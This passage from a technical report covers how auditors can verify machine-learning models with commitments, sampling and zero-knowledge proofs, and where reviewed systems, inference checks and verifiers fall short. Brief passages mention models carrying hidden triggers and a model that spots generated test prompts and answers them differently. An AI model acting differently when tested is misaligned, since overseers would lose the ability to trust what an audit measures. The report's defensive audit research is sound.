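| Guaranteed, F̃ | At most *t* + 2δ in the population | At most *t* + 4δ in the population |
| Bound on each kind of error | 2 · exp(−2nδ²) | 4 · exp(−2 · n_min · δ²) |

Here δ is the sampling error that the auditor allows for, and n_min is the number of records from the smaller group.

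An audit can fail a model that meets the wanted standard, or pass one that misses even the guaranteed standard. For accuracy, the first error requires the model's accuracy on the audit set to be more than δ below its accuracy on the population, and the second requires it to be at least δ above. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each error to 2 · exp(−2nδ²).

The exponent is −8 with 10,000 fresh records and a δ of 0.02, and also with 40,000 records and a δ of 0.01. The bound is about 0.0007 in either case, so both error rates stay below 0.001.

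The guarantee for a fairness claim is looser because each of the two approval rates being compared can be off by δ. If the insurer claims a gap of three percentage points and δ is 0.02, the pass mark is seven points, and a pass guarantees only that the true gap is at most eleven. Keeping both error rates below 0.001 takes about 10,400 records from the smaller group. If that group files a tenth of all claims, the auditor needs to draw about 104,000 claims at random to get that many.

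The accuracy figures are more conservative than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, but it requires more records than necessary when the rates are low, because sample results then vary less. The standard Chernoff bound takes the rates into account. For a claimed 5%, a pass mark of 7% and a guarantee of 9%, it keeps the probability of each kind of wrong result below 0.001 with about 2,630 records instead of 10,000. The work of proving typically grows with the number of records, so this would save the insurer nearly three quarters of it.

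### Why the commitment has to come first

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model doesn't depend on the sample. If the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, testing it on each record is like tossing a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error rate. If the platform picks its model after seeing the records, a valid bound has to cover every model the platform could have picked, so the bound gets looser as the number of candidates grows. If the model is flexible enough to give any pattern of answers to 10,000 yes-or-no claims, there are 2^10,000 possible patterns, and the bound becomes useless.

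The theorem that Luck and colleagues prove is not limited to accuracy. It applies to any property for which someone can limit two probabilities for every possible model: p_fnr, the chance that a model meeting F fails the test, and p_fpr, the chance that a model violating F̃ passes it. With a standard commitment scheme and a standard zero-knowledge proof system, the protocol then has four properties:

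- Completeness: an honest platform whose model meets F fails with probability at most p_fnr.
- Binding: this carries over directly from the commitment scheme.
- Zero knowledge: an auditor who follows the protocol learns nothing about the model except that it meets F. Strictly, this requires a p_fnr so small that nobody would ever see such a failure, because a failure itself reveals something about the model.
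- Relaxed soundness: a platform whose model violates F̃ passes with probability at most about p_fpr + κ, where κ is the error of the proof system itself.

Practical commitments are binding only against a platform that can't break the cryptography. In principle, several models might match the same commitment, and the platform could choose among them once it sees the audit set. The soundness proof addresses this by hypothetically rewinding the platform to the moment after it committed, giving it a new audit set and extracting the model it uses this time. If the two models differ, the platform has found two models for one commitment, which is infeasible. If they are the same, the model was already fixed when the new set was chosen, and a model that violates F̃ passes on that set with probability at most p_fpr.

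The guarantee applies to one audit at a time. If an auditor accepts a 0.1% chance of passing a bad model, an insurer that submits 100 bad models in turn, each tested on a fresh sample, could have nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should therefore record failed attempts and require more evidence as they accumulate.

### Nine earlier systems

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published systems, mainly by checking whether each one makes the platform commit before it learns the audit data. They found six at least partly exposed:

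| System | Property | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs for decision trees (2020) | Accuracy | If the audit set is public, a use its designers suggest |
| zkCNN (2021), for image-recognition networks | Accuracy | If the audit set is public, as above |
| ezDPS (2023), for a classical machine-learning pipeline | Accuracy | If the audit set is public, as above |
| Confidential-PROFITT (2023) | Group fairness | Yes, because the platform supplies the data |
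| P2NIA (2025) | Group fairness | Yes, because the platform supplies the data |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Differential privacy | Yes, because the platform chooses the training data |
| Trustless inference for deep networks (2022) | Accuracy | No, because the platform commits first |
| OATH (2024) | Group fairness | No, because checks continue on customers' queries |
| FairProof (2024) | Individual fairness | No, because it uses no audit set |

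The 2022 system for deep networks lets a platform and a client who don't trust each other ensure that the model is fixed before the platform sees the test set. The platform commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both put money into escrow. The client reveals the test set only after these steps. If the platform can't prove the promised accuracy, or refuses to, it loses its deposit.

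As Luck and colleagues note, the review doesn't show a break in the cryptography of these systems. The proofs establish what their designers claimed, a property of particular data. Three of the six systems are exposed only with public data, and each of these can serve unchanged as the last step of commit-sample-prove. Confidential-PROFITT would be harder to adapt because it also checks fairness at intermediate points in the decision tree, and nobody has yet worked out how well those checks carry over from a sample to a population.

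The reviewers chose the nine systems to illustrate the field, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Some of the papers also give too little detail for a firm verdict. The reviewers did criticize earlier work by one of their own, Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote both Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof. Even the three systems they did not criticize prove facts only about the data they cover, so an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the population has to add the statistical step.

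### The supply of fresh data

The platform needs the records to run its model on them, so an audit set can normally be used only once. If experts have to decide the correct outcomes and spend five minutes on each claim, 10,000 claims take about 830 hours, and the next audit needs another 10,000 claims.

Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new data every time. Secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute on their private inputs without revealing them, could hide the records from the platform during the audit, but it adds cryptographic work on top of the proof. The auditor could also keep checking customers' own queries while the model is in use, as OATH does. That removes the need for a separate sample, but the first customers have to use the model before anyone has checked its fairness on real queries, and accuracy can't be measured until the correct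 outcomes are known.

### Why privacy certificates are harder to repair

Commit-sample-prove works for accuracy because the auditor can supply the test data. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure and its training data, so the auditor can't test for it by drawing an audit set. A proof of private training, such as Confidential-DPproof, shows that the platform followed the procedure on data that the platform itself chose and committed to.

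The choice matters because the privacy formula protects each record separately, while customers want protection for the whole person. With an ε of 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an outcome by only about a tenth, but ten records about the same customer can multiply it by up to e^1, or about 2.7. The procedure ran correctly and the certificate is valid, but the customer has much less protection than the certificate suggests. This happens in honest systems too. Luck and colleagues cite earlier work on database queries, where the standard guarantees failed when one user had contributed several entries.

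Replacing the proof with a direct test of privacy doesn't solve the problem. In such a test, the auditor typically uses the finished model to infer whether a given record was in the training data. These tests often take a lot of computation, and they depend on assumptions about the training data that the auditor can't check.

One possible fix is to have each person sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key. The platform would then prove that every training record carries a valid signature and that no two signatures come from the same key. Nobody has built an efficient version or proved that it stops other manipulations of the data. Someone independent would also have to confirm that each key belongs to a different real person, since a platform could otherwise create keys for customers who don't exist.

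### Certifying without a test set

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) try to avoid audit sets altogether by looking for signs in the model itself that it will do well on new data. Theory limits how much performance can differ between old and new data, but for modern networks these limits are usually too loose to be informative. The weak point of this approach, too, is that it depends on trust in the training data.

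Models tend to do better on new data if small changes to their weights barely affect their error on the training data. Earlier measures of this sensitivity changed the weights once. Directional sharpness changes them several times in a row, each time using a small random batch of training examples, and records how much the error rises at each step. If a model only appears stable, its error tends to jump sharply after a few steps. In the experiments, the measure detected overfitted models and models with hidden triggers that ordinary test accuracy had missed.

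Proving it also takes far less time than proving the whole training run. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network, the proof took 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the training data step by step would take an estimated 118,671 hours.

However, Tan and colleagues offer only a correlation, so a good score doesn't let an auditor say, with a known chance of being wrong, that the error rate is below 9%, as a fresh sample does. They also assume that someone has authenticated the training data, and they exclude platforms that choose or invent it. Their certificate could be a useful warning sign in an audit, but it can't replace a fresh sample when the auditor distrusts the platform.

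### When the audit data come from a generator

How well a certificate based on generated cases applies to real customers depends on τ, the total variation distance between the two populations. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability in one population and its probability in the other.

A simple rate is easy to correct. "The model decides wrongly" is an event, so its probability differs by at most τ between the two populations. If τ is 0.02 and the audit shows that the error rate on generated claims is at most 10%, the error rate on real claims is at most 12%.

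Rates within a group can be much further off. Suppose the group makes up at least a share β of the generated population, with β greater than τ. Couteau and colleagues show that the group's rate in the real population differs from its rate in the generated one by at most

2τ / (β − τ)

A group's approval rate is the share of all customers who are in the group and approved, divided by the share who are in the group. Each share can be off by τ, which gives the 2τ in the bound's numerator, and the real group may be as small as β − τ, which gives the denominator. If τ is 0.02 and the group makes up 10% of the data, the bound is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. An approval rate of 77% among generated women would then be compatible with any rate above 27% among real women.

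The formula overstates the danger because it assumes that both shares can have their worst possible errors independently. A direct calculation gives a worst case of τ/β, which is 0.2 here. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 generated customers are women and the model approves 770 of them, the real population could be identical except that 200 of the approved women are replaced by women the model rejects. That changes 2% of the population and lowers the women's approval rate from 77% to 57%. If the model approves 80% of men, the gap is three points in the certificate but 23 points in reality. The mismatch is also likely to be worst for small groups, since generators often represent minorities and unusual cases poorly.

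Couteau and colleagues point out that establishing a value for τ, which their protocols don't supply, may take many real samples or strong assumptions. Without that value, the certificate applies only to the generated data. Showing that a generator is bad is much easier. If a program flags 60% of generated cases as artificial but only 10% of real ones, τ is at least 0.5, and the bounds above are useless. Failing to find such a program doesn't prove that τ is small. Detectable differences between generated and real data matter particularly for chatbots, because a model that can recognise generated prompts can also respond to them differently.

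The same arithmetic applies to outdated real data. A sample of this year's claims supports a statement about this year's population, and if next year's population differs by τ, the guarantee weakens by the same amounts. Uddin and colleagues propose that banks prove how far the distribution of new records has moved from that of the records used for validation. The examiner would supply a new random value to prevent banks from reusing an old proof. The researchers have specified this check but not built it.

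## How can users know that the audited model is the one answering them?

An audit certificate covers one committed model, so it protects customers only if that model also produces their answers. Suppose the insurer commits to a fair model, passes an audit on fresh data, and then runs a harsher model on its customers' claims. The certificate stays valid because nothing in it refers to those claims. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, call this the deployment integrity gap and compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently in tests than on the road.

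The most direct remedy is a proof of inference for every answer. The customer checks that the proof uses the same commitment as the auditor's certificate. But producing such a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

### Recording every answer and proving a few

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a scheme for checking that a platform answers its customers with the audited model. Customers keep a record of each answer, which takes little computation, and the platform later gives proofs for only a sample of the answers. The scheme works with any model that gives each person a score, and it has three phases.

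1. Certification. The platform commits to its model, to a cut-off score for each group, and to a dataset. It then proves that the gap in approval rates on that dataset is within an agreed limit.
2. Service. The customer sends a digitally signed claim, and the platform returns a signed decision. The two sides also toss coins together to supply any randomness the model needs. The customer then hashes the claim, the coins and the decision, and sends the hash to the auditor.
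3. Audit. The platform commits to all the claims and decisions and proves that the gap across the whole record is within the limit. The auditor then picks the same number of records at random from each group. For each one, the platform proves that the certified model gives that decision and that the record matches the customer's hash.

Choosing a flattering dataset in the first phase gains the platform little, because the third phase measures the gap again on real customers.

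To misstate the gap between two approval rates by ε, the platform has to falsify at least a fraction ε/2 of one group's records. The earlier spot-check formula therefore applies within each group. With 182 checks per group, the chance of missing a misstatement of five percentage points is below 1%, however many customers the insurer has. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 checks per group in their tests. That many checks would miss a one-point misstatement about five times in a billion, and a quarter-point one 0.9% of the time.

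In the tests, all the parties ran on one laptop, and the model was a logistic regression. Certification took from 10 seconds for a dataset of about 2,000 people to 157 seconds for one of 45,000. Each answer took about a quarter of a second, and the final audit of 7,600 records took about 83 minutes. Most of that time was spent checking the customers' hashes inside the proof.

Auditing larger models takes far longer. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per answered query, averaged over all answers, including those the auditor never checks. Their figures for logistic regression imply about a million answers, so the audit would take roughly 112 days. With 182 checks per group instead of 3,800, it would take five or six days. The scheme can use any proof of inference, so faster provers would shorten this further. At FlashProve's rate, proving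 364 decisions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 56 minutes, not counting the commitment to the weights or the hash checks.

### What the scheme asks of customers

Customers take no part in the final audit, but their software has to sign each claim, check the platform's signature and send the hash. If a customer never sends the hash, the auditor has no independent record of that decision. An insurer could therefore use another model for customers whose software doesn't take part.

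Franzese and colleagues assume that the platform, the auditor and the customers don't collude, that customers report their data truthfully, and that someone has confirmed that every customer is real. Without the last assumption, the insurer could hide a gap in approval rates by inventing customers. Suppose it approves 80% of men but only 60% of women (3,000 of 5,000). If it invented another 5,000 women with claims that the model is sure to approve, the women's rate would also be 80%, and every decision in the record would still be a genuine output of the certified model.

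The audit also protects customers as a group better than it protects any one of them. With 7,600 checks among a million answers, a single false denial has less than a 1% chance of being checked. But the customer holds a signed copy of the decision and could ask a court to order a proof of it. A customer who dislikes a decision might also submit a false hash to make the insurer look dishonest, so the signatures help settle who is at fault when a check fails.

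### The model that can be proved and the model that runs

An honest platform that serves a floating-point model often can't prove its answers with a prover built for the integer version. FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point service with the choices of their integer model. Ticong reports that every reply differed from the integer model's top choice at one or more positions. This shows that the two versions of the model are incompatible, but it isn't evidence that anyone swapped one model for another.

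According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model ranks a different token first than the 16-bit original does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout, even at the lower rate.

Sable's integer models agree with their originals less often than that, but they score almost as well on standard tests. The table gives Solberg's results for three models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

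| Model | Same top token as the original | MMLU: integer, original | GSM8K: integer, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 81.8%, 83.2% | 88.0%, 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.4%, 81.8% | 92.2%, 93.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 78.0%, 79.6% | 91.4%, 92.7% |

Two versions of a model can score similarly but behave differently. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, while the original floating-point version did so in only 92. A common 8-bit compressed version did so in 324, so the effect isn't limited to provable models. An auditor who measured the rate of harmful replies on the integer version couldn't assume the same rate for the floating-point one, so it is safer to audit and serve the same version.

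An answer depends on the prompt as well as the weights. *VeriLLM*, a 2025 paper on checking inference run by outside providers, includes altered prompts among the changes that a provider can make without telling anyone, and gives commercial interests as one motive. For example, an insurer could leave its model untouched and add a hidden instruction to deny doubtful claims. Sable prevents this by requiring the customer to see the whole input, including the platform's own instructions. A proof for a different input fails. Song's design keeps the instructions secret but includes them in the commitment, so the platform can't change them for one customer without detection.

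### What the looser checks establish

FlashProve's looser policy for stored replies accepts a token that isn't the integer model's highest-scoring one, as long as the scores stay within set limits. Ticong points out that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A cheaper model or a person could have written text that the committed model scores within those limits.

Strict limits can still rule out many substitutes for a long reply, but they may be useless for a one-word decision. If the committed model narrowly prefers "approved" to "denied" and the limits allow both, the insurer can obtain a valid proof for either. A customer also has to check which tokens the proof covers. Solberg notes that FlashProve will verify a reply that the platform cut short as if it were complete. A customer could receive a denial with a valid proof but without the sentence explaining how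 to appeal.

Song's system allows for rounding and also checks that the platform drew each sampled token by the committed rule. At the default settings, however, a platform can break that rule for just under half of the tokens in every reply. The check is still enough to catch a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, which is the cheating the design targets. It isn't enough for an insurance decision, where changing one word in a long letter can reverse the outcome. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

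Any tolerance wide enough to accept ordinary rounding differences also accepts shortcuts that change the results just as little. Song estimated that, on a 4-billion-parameter model, a provider who knew exactly which parts of the attention calculation to skip could save 34 to 55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Because their effect on the results is so small, these shortcuts deprive the customer of computing time more than of a correct answer.

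### What the cheaper checks require one to trust

Several methods give evidence that a particular model produced an answer, using much less computation than a full cryptographic proof. Each relies on trusting a manufacturer, another party or a statistical pattern in place of some of the cryptography.

| Check | What one has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attack | 1.05 to 2.13 times ordinary inference, for image-recognition networks |
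| Re-execution | At least one honest party among those that run the model | A further run for each party |
| Activation fingerprints | A checker who holds the weights, and a reliable line between rounding and cheating | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a checking run |
| Randomly opened traces | That cheating disturbs enough of the computation for a sample to reveal it | Milliseconds of proving |
| Privacy-based protocols | That the computing parties don't all collude, and that a trusted party prepared the test data | 22 seconds per generated token for a 7-billion-parameter model |

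Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip, which then signs a statement of what it loaded. If the statement includes the fingerprint of the audited weights, a customer can link the running service to the certificate. Scaramuzza and colleagues took the hardware figures in the table from earlier work. They warn that a flaw in the chip's internal code, or a side-channel attack (one that infers secrets from physical signs such as timing), could defeat both the secrecy and the check. Song adds that the approach ties a service to particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. For a platform that already uses suitable chips, it is still the cheapest way to cover every answer without revealing the model.

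Re-execution needs no special chips. Two parties run the same model on the same input, and if their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where their computations differ. The referee compares their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. Twenty comparisons narrow a million steps to one, which the referee recomputes. Honest parties must get results that are identical to the last bit, so with floating-point arithmetic they have to use the same hardware and software and process the same number of requests at a time. The bigger obstacle for the insurer is that it would have to give an independent party its secret weights.

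*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require exact agreement. The provider keeps a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A checker later runs the model over the finished text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A fingerprint for a 1,024-token reply takes about 8 kilobytes, compared with 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. But the checker needs the weights and the full input, and customers of a closed service don't have both. An auditor with confidential access to the insurer's model could use the method, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

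In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a trace of the whole computation with a Merkle tree, then opens only the entries along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. A wholly different model would leave inconsistencies in many places, but a random path can easily miss a change to a few numbers. Opening an entry also reveals it, so a platform that must hide its weights would need further protection.

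### Hiding the test inside the question

A provider that can't read a customer's prompt can't tell which part of it is a test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) build two protocols on this idea in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. The customer inserts three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the real tokens. The provider computes on the encrypted text, and the customer compares the scores returned for the test tokens with the known correct scores.

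The scores can distinguish a model from a slightly altered version of it. Rounding changed them by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471 and 8-bit compression by at least 3,499. The check is weaker against a provider that skips tokens. If three test tokens are added to a 128-token prompt and the provider skips one of the 131 tokens at random, it still processes all three test tokens with a probability of 128/131, or about 98%.

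The second protocol therefore adds one of 100 random signals to every token of the prompt and tests whether the signal can be recovered from the output. A small program recognises the right signal about 99% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each of 128 tokens and the customer required all of them to match, an honest provider would fail about 72% of the time. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reject honest providers and accept dishonest ones.

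The second protocol ran with two computing parties that each held part of the encrypted data. It took 22 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM took 370 seconds to prove one, and the reported overall advantage was about 15 times. That comparison is now out of date because the zkLLM figure for a 100-token reply adds up a hundred separate proofs, whereas newer provers cover a finished reply in one pass. The privacy-based protocol needs about 38 minutes for those 100 tokens, while FlashProve proves a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens on a much larger model in under four minutes.

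The protocol also assumes that the weights are public and that a trusted party has calculated the correct test scores in advance. Its main remaining advantage is that it hides the customer's prompt from the provider, which an ordinary proof of inference doesn't do.

### When a full proof is the right tool

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested ZKMLOps, a framework that turns zero-knowledge proofs into a repeatable audit procedure. For a logistic regression with 110 parameters, an ordinary prediction took 4.7 microseconds, while a full proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.14 seconds.

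For the logistic regression, proving one prediction in ten lowered the average time per prediction to 59 milliseconds, and proving one in a thousand lowered it to 1.5 milliseconds. The platform links the remaining predictions in a chain of hashes so it can't rewrite them later, but they have no proof of their own. The one-in-a-thousand figure is unreliable because each run had only 300 predictions, so most runs at that rate would include no proof. At 0.6 seconds per proof, the long-run average should be about 0.6 milliseconds, not 1.5. A second small model took no longer at that rate than it did for ordinary predictions, which suggests that none of its predictions were selected for proof.

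They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where an auditor checks a particular decision, possibly months later, and won't rely on a chip maker or on separate parties not colluding. For a continuous stream of answers, they prefer proving a sample, or using trusted hardware where the parties accept it. The conclusion is sensible, but the measurements behind it are limited, because the full proofs cover small models and the figures for hardware and multi-party methods come from other researchers' tests on different networks.

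ZKMLOps alone can't show that the audited model is the one answering users, because its proofs cover the committed files and not the running service. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest adding trusted hardware, a signed public log of every model the service loads, or a hash chain of all the answers it serves. The insurer could therefore keep a record of every decision, which takes little compute, and generate a full proof when a customer disputes one. To produce that proof, it would have to keep the weights of each retired model and the exact input for every claim.

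## Could a false proof be accepted?

A false proof will almost never pass a correct verifier by luck alone. A court that checks the insurer's certificate has more reason to worry that a cryptographic assumption has failed or that the checking software has a bug.

### The odds of passing by luck

A proof system's soundness error is an upper limit on the probability that a false proof passes. For Sable, Solberg calculates that a platform that computes *Q* hashes succeeds with a probability of at most about

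Q · 2^−103.4 + Q² / 2^256

The first term covers challenges that happen to let a false proof pass, and the second covers collisions, in which two different inputs have the same hash. The first term reaches 1 at 2^103.4 hashes, which would take a platform about 400 billion years to compute at a trillion hashes per second.

The figure of 2^−103.4 comes from the weakest of several tests:

| What has to go wrong | Chance per attempt | Chance per hash, counting the puzzle |
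|---|---|---|
| Every opened position misses the falsehood | 2^−73.4 | 2^−103.4 |
| A value outside the table passes the lookup test | 2^−92.9 | 2^−103.9 |
| A false sum survives one sumcheck round | 2^−119.7 | No puzzle |
| Combining several lists hides the errors in one of them | 2^−163.6 | No puzzle |

The puzzles make each private retry slower, but they don't make lucky challenges rarer. Sable uses a billion-hash puzzle to protect the opened positions and a smaller one, of about 2,000 hashes, to protect the lookup test. A live auditor would see failed attempts, so it could drop the puzzles and open fewer positions. By Solberg's figures, opening 84 positions instead of 153 would leave a cheating platform less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

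Song's system needs 315 samples when the platform's own hash selects them and 153 when the seed comes from outside. The two counts aren't comparable, because the first limits the error to 2^−40 and the second only to 2^−20. By the same arithmetic, limiting the error to 2^−40 with an outside seed would take about 213 samples.

Specialists usually state soundness in bits, and by that measure Sable has about 103. Attestable advertises 100 bits for its prover, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable has published no soundness analysis to support the figure.

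One step in Sable's analysis is not exactly covered by any published theorem. That step produces the last row of the table, where the margin is so wide that a bound a billion times weaker wouldn't change the total. A flaw in the argument could still change it, and nobody has yet checked Sable's protocol by machine.

### What the number assumes about the hash

Solberg's bound assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random one, an assumption called the random-oracle model. A real hash function, such as the BLAKE3 function Sable uses, is a fixed public program and can only approximate this. Sable's security also requires that nobody can find collisions in BLAKE3, since a platform that found one could open a Merkle tree to two different values.

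Sable generates challenges quickly by chaining BLAKE3's inner function in a non-standard mode that Solberg designed. A known theorem supports this design if the inner function is ideal, but confidence in standard BLAKE3 doesn't automatically extend to the new mode.

Cryptographers have long known of protocols that are secure in the random-oracle model but insecure with every real hash function, though they had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the same weakness affects a class of protocols in practical use. These protocols are based on GKR, the chain of sumchecks behind many proofs for neural networks, and use the Fiat–Shamir method of taking challenges from a hash.

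Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the finding to proof systems that first convert a program into equations. If the conversion handles sufficiently complex programs, someone who controls the program's code can get a false proof accepted. Fenzi also proved that these systems can be repaired by requiring the prover to derive the first challenge from the finished equations instead of the program that generated them.

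The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the affected situations "highly contrived", but concluded that general proofs of Fiat–Shamir's security are now impossible. The protocols are ordinary, but the computation being proved is contrived, because an attacker has to design it for the attack.

An auditor should therefore not let the insurer write the program that the certificate covers. Sable also uses GKR, but it proves a fixed function whose description must come from a public registry. This leaves a platform little room to plant a hostile program, though Sable may still be vulnerable.

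A live auditor can avoid these attacks by sending random challenges after each of the platform's messages, so that there are no hash-generated challenges to exploit. The Merkle trees still depend on the hash function. If each of Sable's roughly 506,000 challenges for a 4,096-token text took its own 20-millisecond round trip, a single proof would take nearly three hours. That is practical for a few important decisions, so an auditor could accept certificates for most answers and demand live proofs for a random handful, although a live proof would convince only that auditor.

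### Elliptic curves, trusted setups and quantum computers

Commitments built on elliptic curves are binding only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Adding a point on the curve to itself *n* times is easy, but working out *n* from the result is infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are large. A large quantum computer could find *n*, and an insurer that had one could pass off a different model as the one it had committed to earlier.

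Some elliptic-curve commitments also need a trusted setup. In KZG, a widely used scheme, someone first chooses a secret number *s* and publishes curve points that encode its powers. The commitment to a polynomial encodes the polynomial's value at *s*. If *s* is 10, for example, the polynomials 3 + 2x and 13 + x both equal 23 at *s*, so they have the same commitment. Anyone who knows *s* can find such pairs and use them to prove false values.

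An insurer that ran this setup itself could therefore forge its certificates. The usual solution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random number. Nobody can reconstruct *s* if at least one of them deletes their number, so the auditor only has to trust that someone did. Other elliptic-curve schemes avoid the secret by generating their points with a public procedure. Hash-based commitments need no secret setup either.

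Quantum computers threaten hash functions less. Quantum search could reduce the number of hashes an attack needs to about its square root, which for Sable means about 2^52 instead of 2^103. At a million hashes per second, one quantum computer would still need more than a century. Designers could also restore the security margin by opening more positions.

The date of a proof matters if its cryptography is later broken. A court that checked an elliptic-curve proof before large quantum computers existed can still rely on the result, but a proof that first appears afterwards could be forged. A customer who expects a long dispute should therefore have an independent party record the proof's fingerprint early.

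New attacks may also come from AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other improves attacks on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The commitments in Sable and FlashProve use neither HAWK nor AES. HAWK relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, so progress in attacking it doesn't weaken a proof built only on hashes. Such progress could affect the signed records that customers keep in a scheme like OATH, if the parties chose a lattice-based signature. Each certificate should name its hash function, curve and parameters so that people can later tell whether a new attack affects it.

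### Mistakes in the verifier

A faulty verifier can accept a false proof. A faulty prover can leak secrets or fail to prove true claims, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false one. In one verifier in real use, a challenge didn't depend on everything it was supposed to cover, so a dishonest prover could have forged proofs until a security audit found the error.

Tests catch only some of these mistakes. Solberg's tests corrupt each message of a proof in turn and confirm that Sable's verifier rejects every altered proof. They also include forgeries aimed at particular weaknesses, such as values that wrap around the prime. The tests run on a small two-layer model and can't rule out a forgery that nobody has thought of.

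FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's soundness in the proof assistant Lean. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so everyday checking uses a separate C++ program. Ticong notes that the guarantees don't automatically extend to that program. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, and the developers supply a visual tool to help. The repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, so an auditor can't count on anyone to fix errors found later.

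For an important decision, an auditor could run both verifiers and accept the proof only if both accept it. A mistake in the C++ program alone would then not cause the auditor to accept a false proof.

### Mistakes in the statement that Lean checks

Formal checking can find errors that people miss. The company Succinct announced VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, which rests on about 30 pages of new mathematics. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how an AI model translated the main theorems into Lean and proved them.

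This revealed that one zero-knowledge claim was too strong. According to the paper, an honest auditor could imitate the exchange exactly without the prover, but the imitation was only extremely close. The error didn't affect soundness, and Dalal says it makes no difference to practical versions, which take their challenges from a hash.

The AI model also made mistakes in the definitions, which Lean can't detect because it checks only whether a theorem follows from them. In one case, the model defined a dishonest prover that lacked some of the information a real one would have by that point in the protocol. A soundness theorem about such a prover can be correct and still fail to rule out real attacks. People therefore spent most of their time reviewing the definitions and theorem statements, over dozens of iterations. The whole effort took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas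 such work usually takes about ten times as long.

A claim that a system is "formally verified" can also cover only part of the system. Succinct's SP1 proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. An Ethereum Foundation review found that SP1's verification work had proved certain processor instructions sound, but had assumed that the memory handling, some lookup tables, and the connections between the system's parts were correct. An error in one of those tables could let a verifier accept a false result even if every theorem about the instructions were true.

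Engineers can also translate the running code into Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) did this for eight pieces of proof software. These included arithmetic in the field that Sable uses, but not Sable's own code. They warn that a bug in one folding step can silently corrupt every proof a system produces.

One example is a function that decides how many times to fold a list in each round. An AI prover showed that the function never folds the list past its intended final size. But the theorem, as printed, covers only calls where no more data is added to the list later. A machine-checked proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions, so the auditor has to read those conditions.

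Lean is a program and could contain bugs. Its core, the kernel, checks each completed proof. Independently written kernels can expose errors in one another when their results differ (Lean, 2026, presentation).

It is easier to judge what a formal proof covers when its author marks the limits. Song labels each technical claim as an assumption, a measurement, an estimate, a proof on paper, a proof in Lean or an open question. One open question is whether the newest version of the prover can be proved to keep the model secret.

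## Who would require such proofs, and would they improve accountability?

The main EU and US rules that mandate checks of AI models and online platforms don't require cryptographic proofs or specify whether an auditor may accept one. EU lawmakers know of the technique, since their 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets recommends zero-knowledge proofs to let people confirm a fact about themselves without revealing the data behind it. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, mentions cryptographic methods for showing where content came from, but not for auditing a model.

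### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Who checks | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An independent auditor, at least once a year | All relevant data and premises |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider itself | Its own system and records |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | An independent assessment body | Documents and datasets, and the trained model as a last resort |
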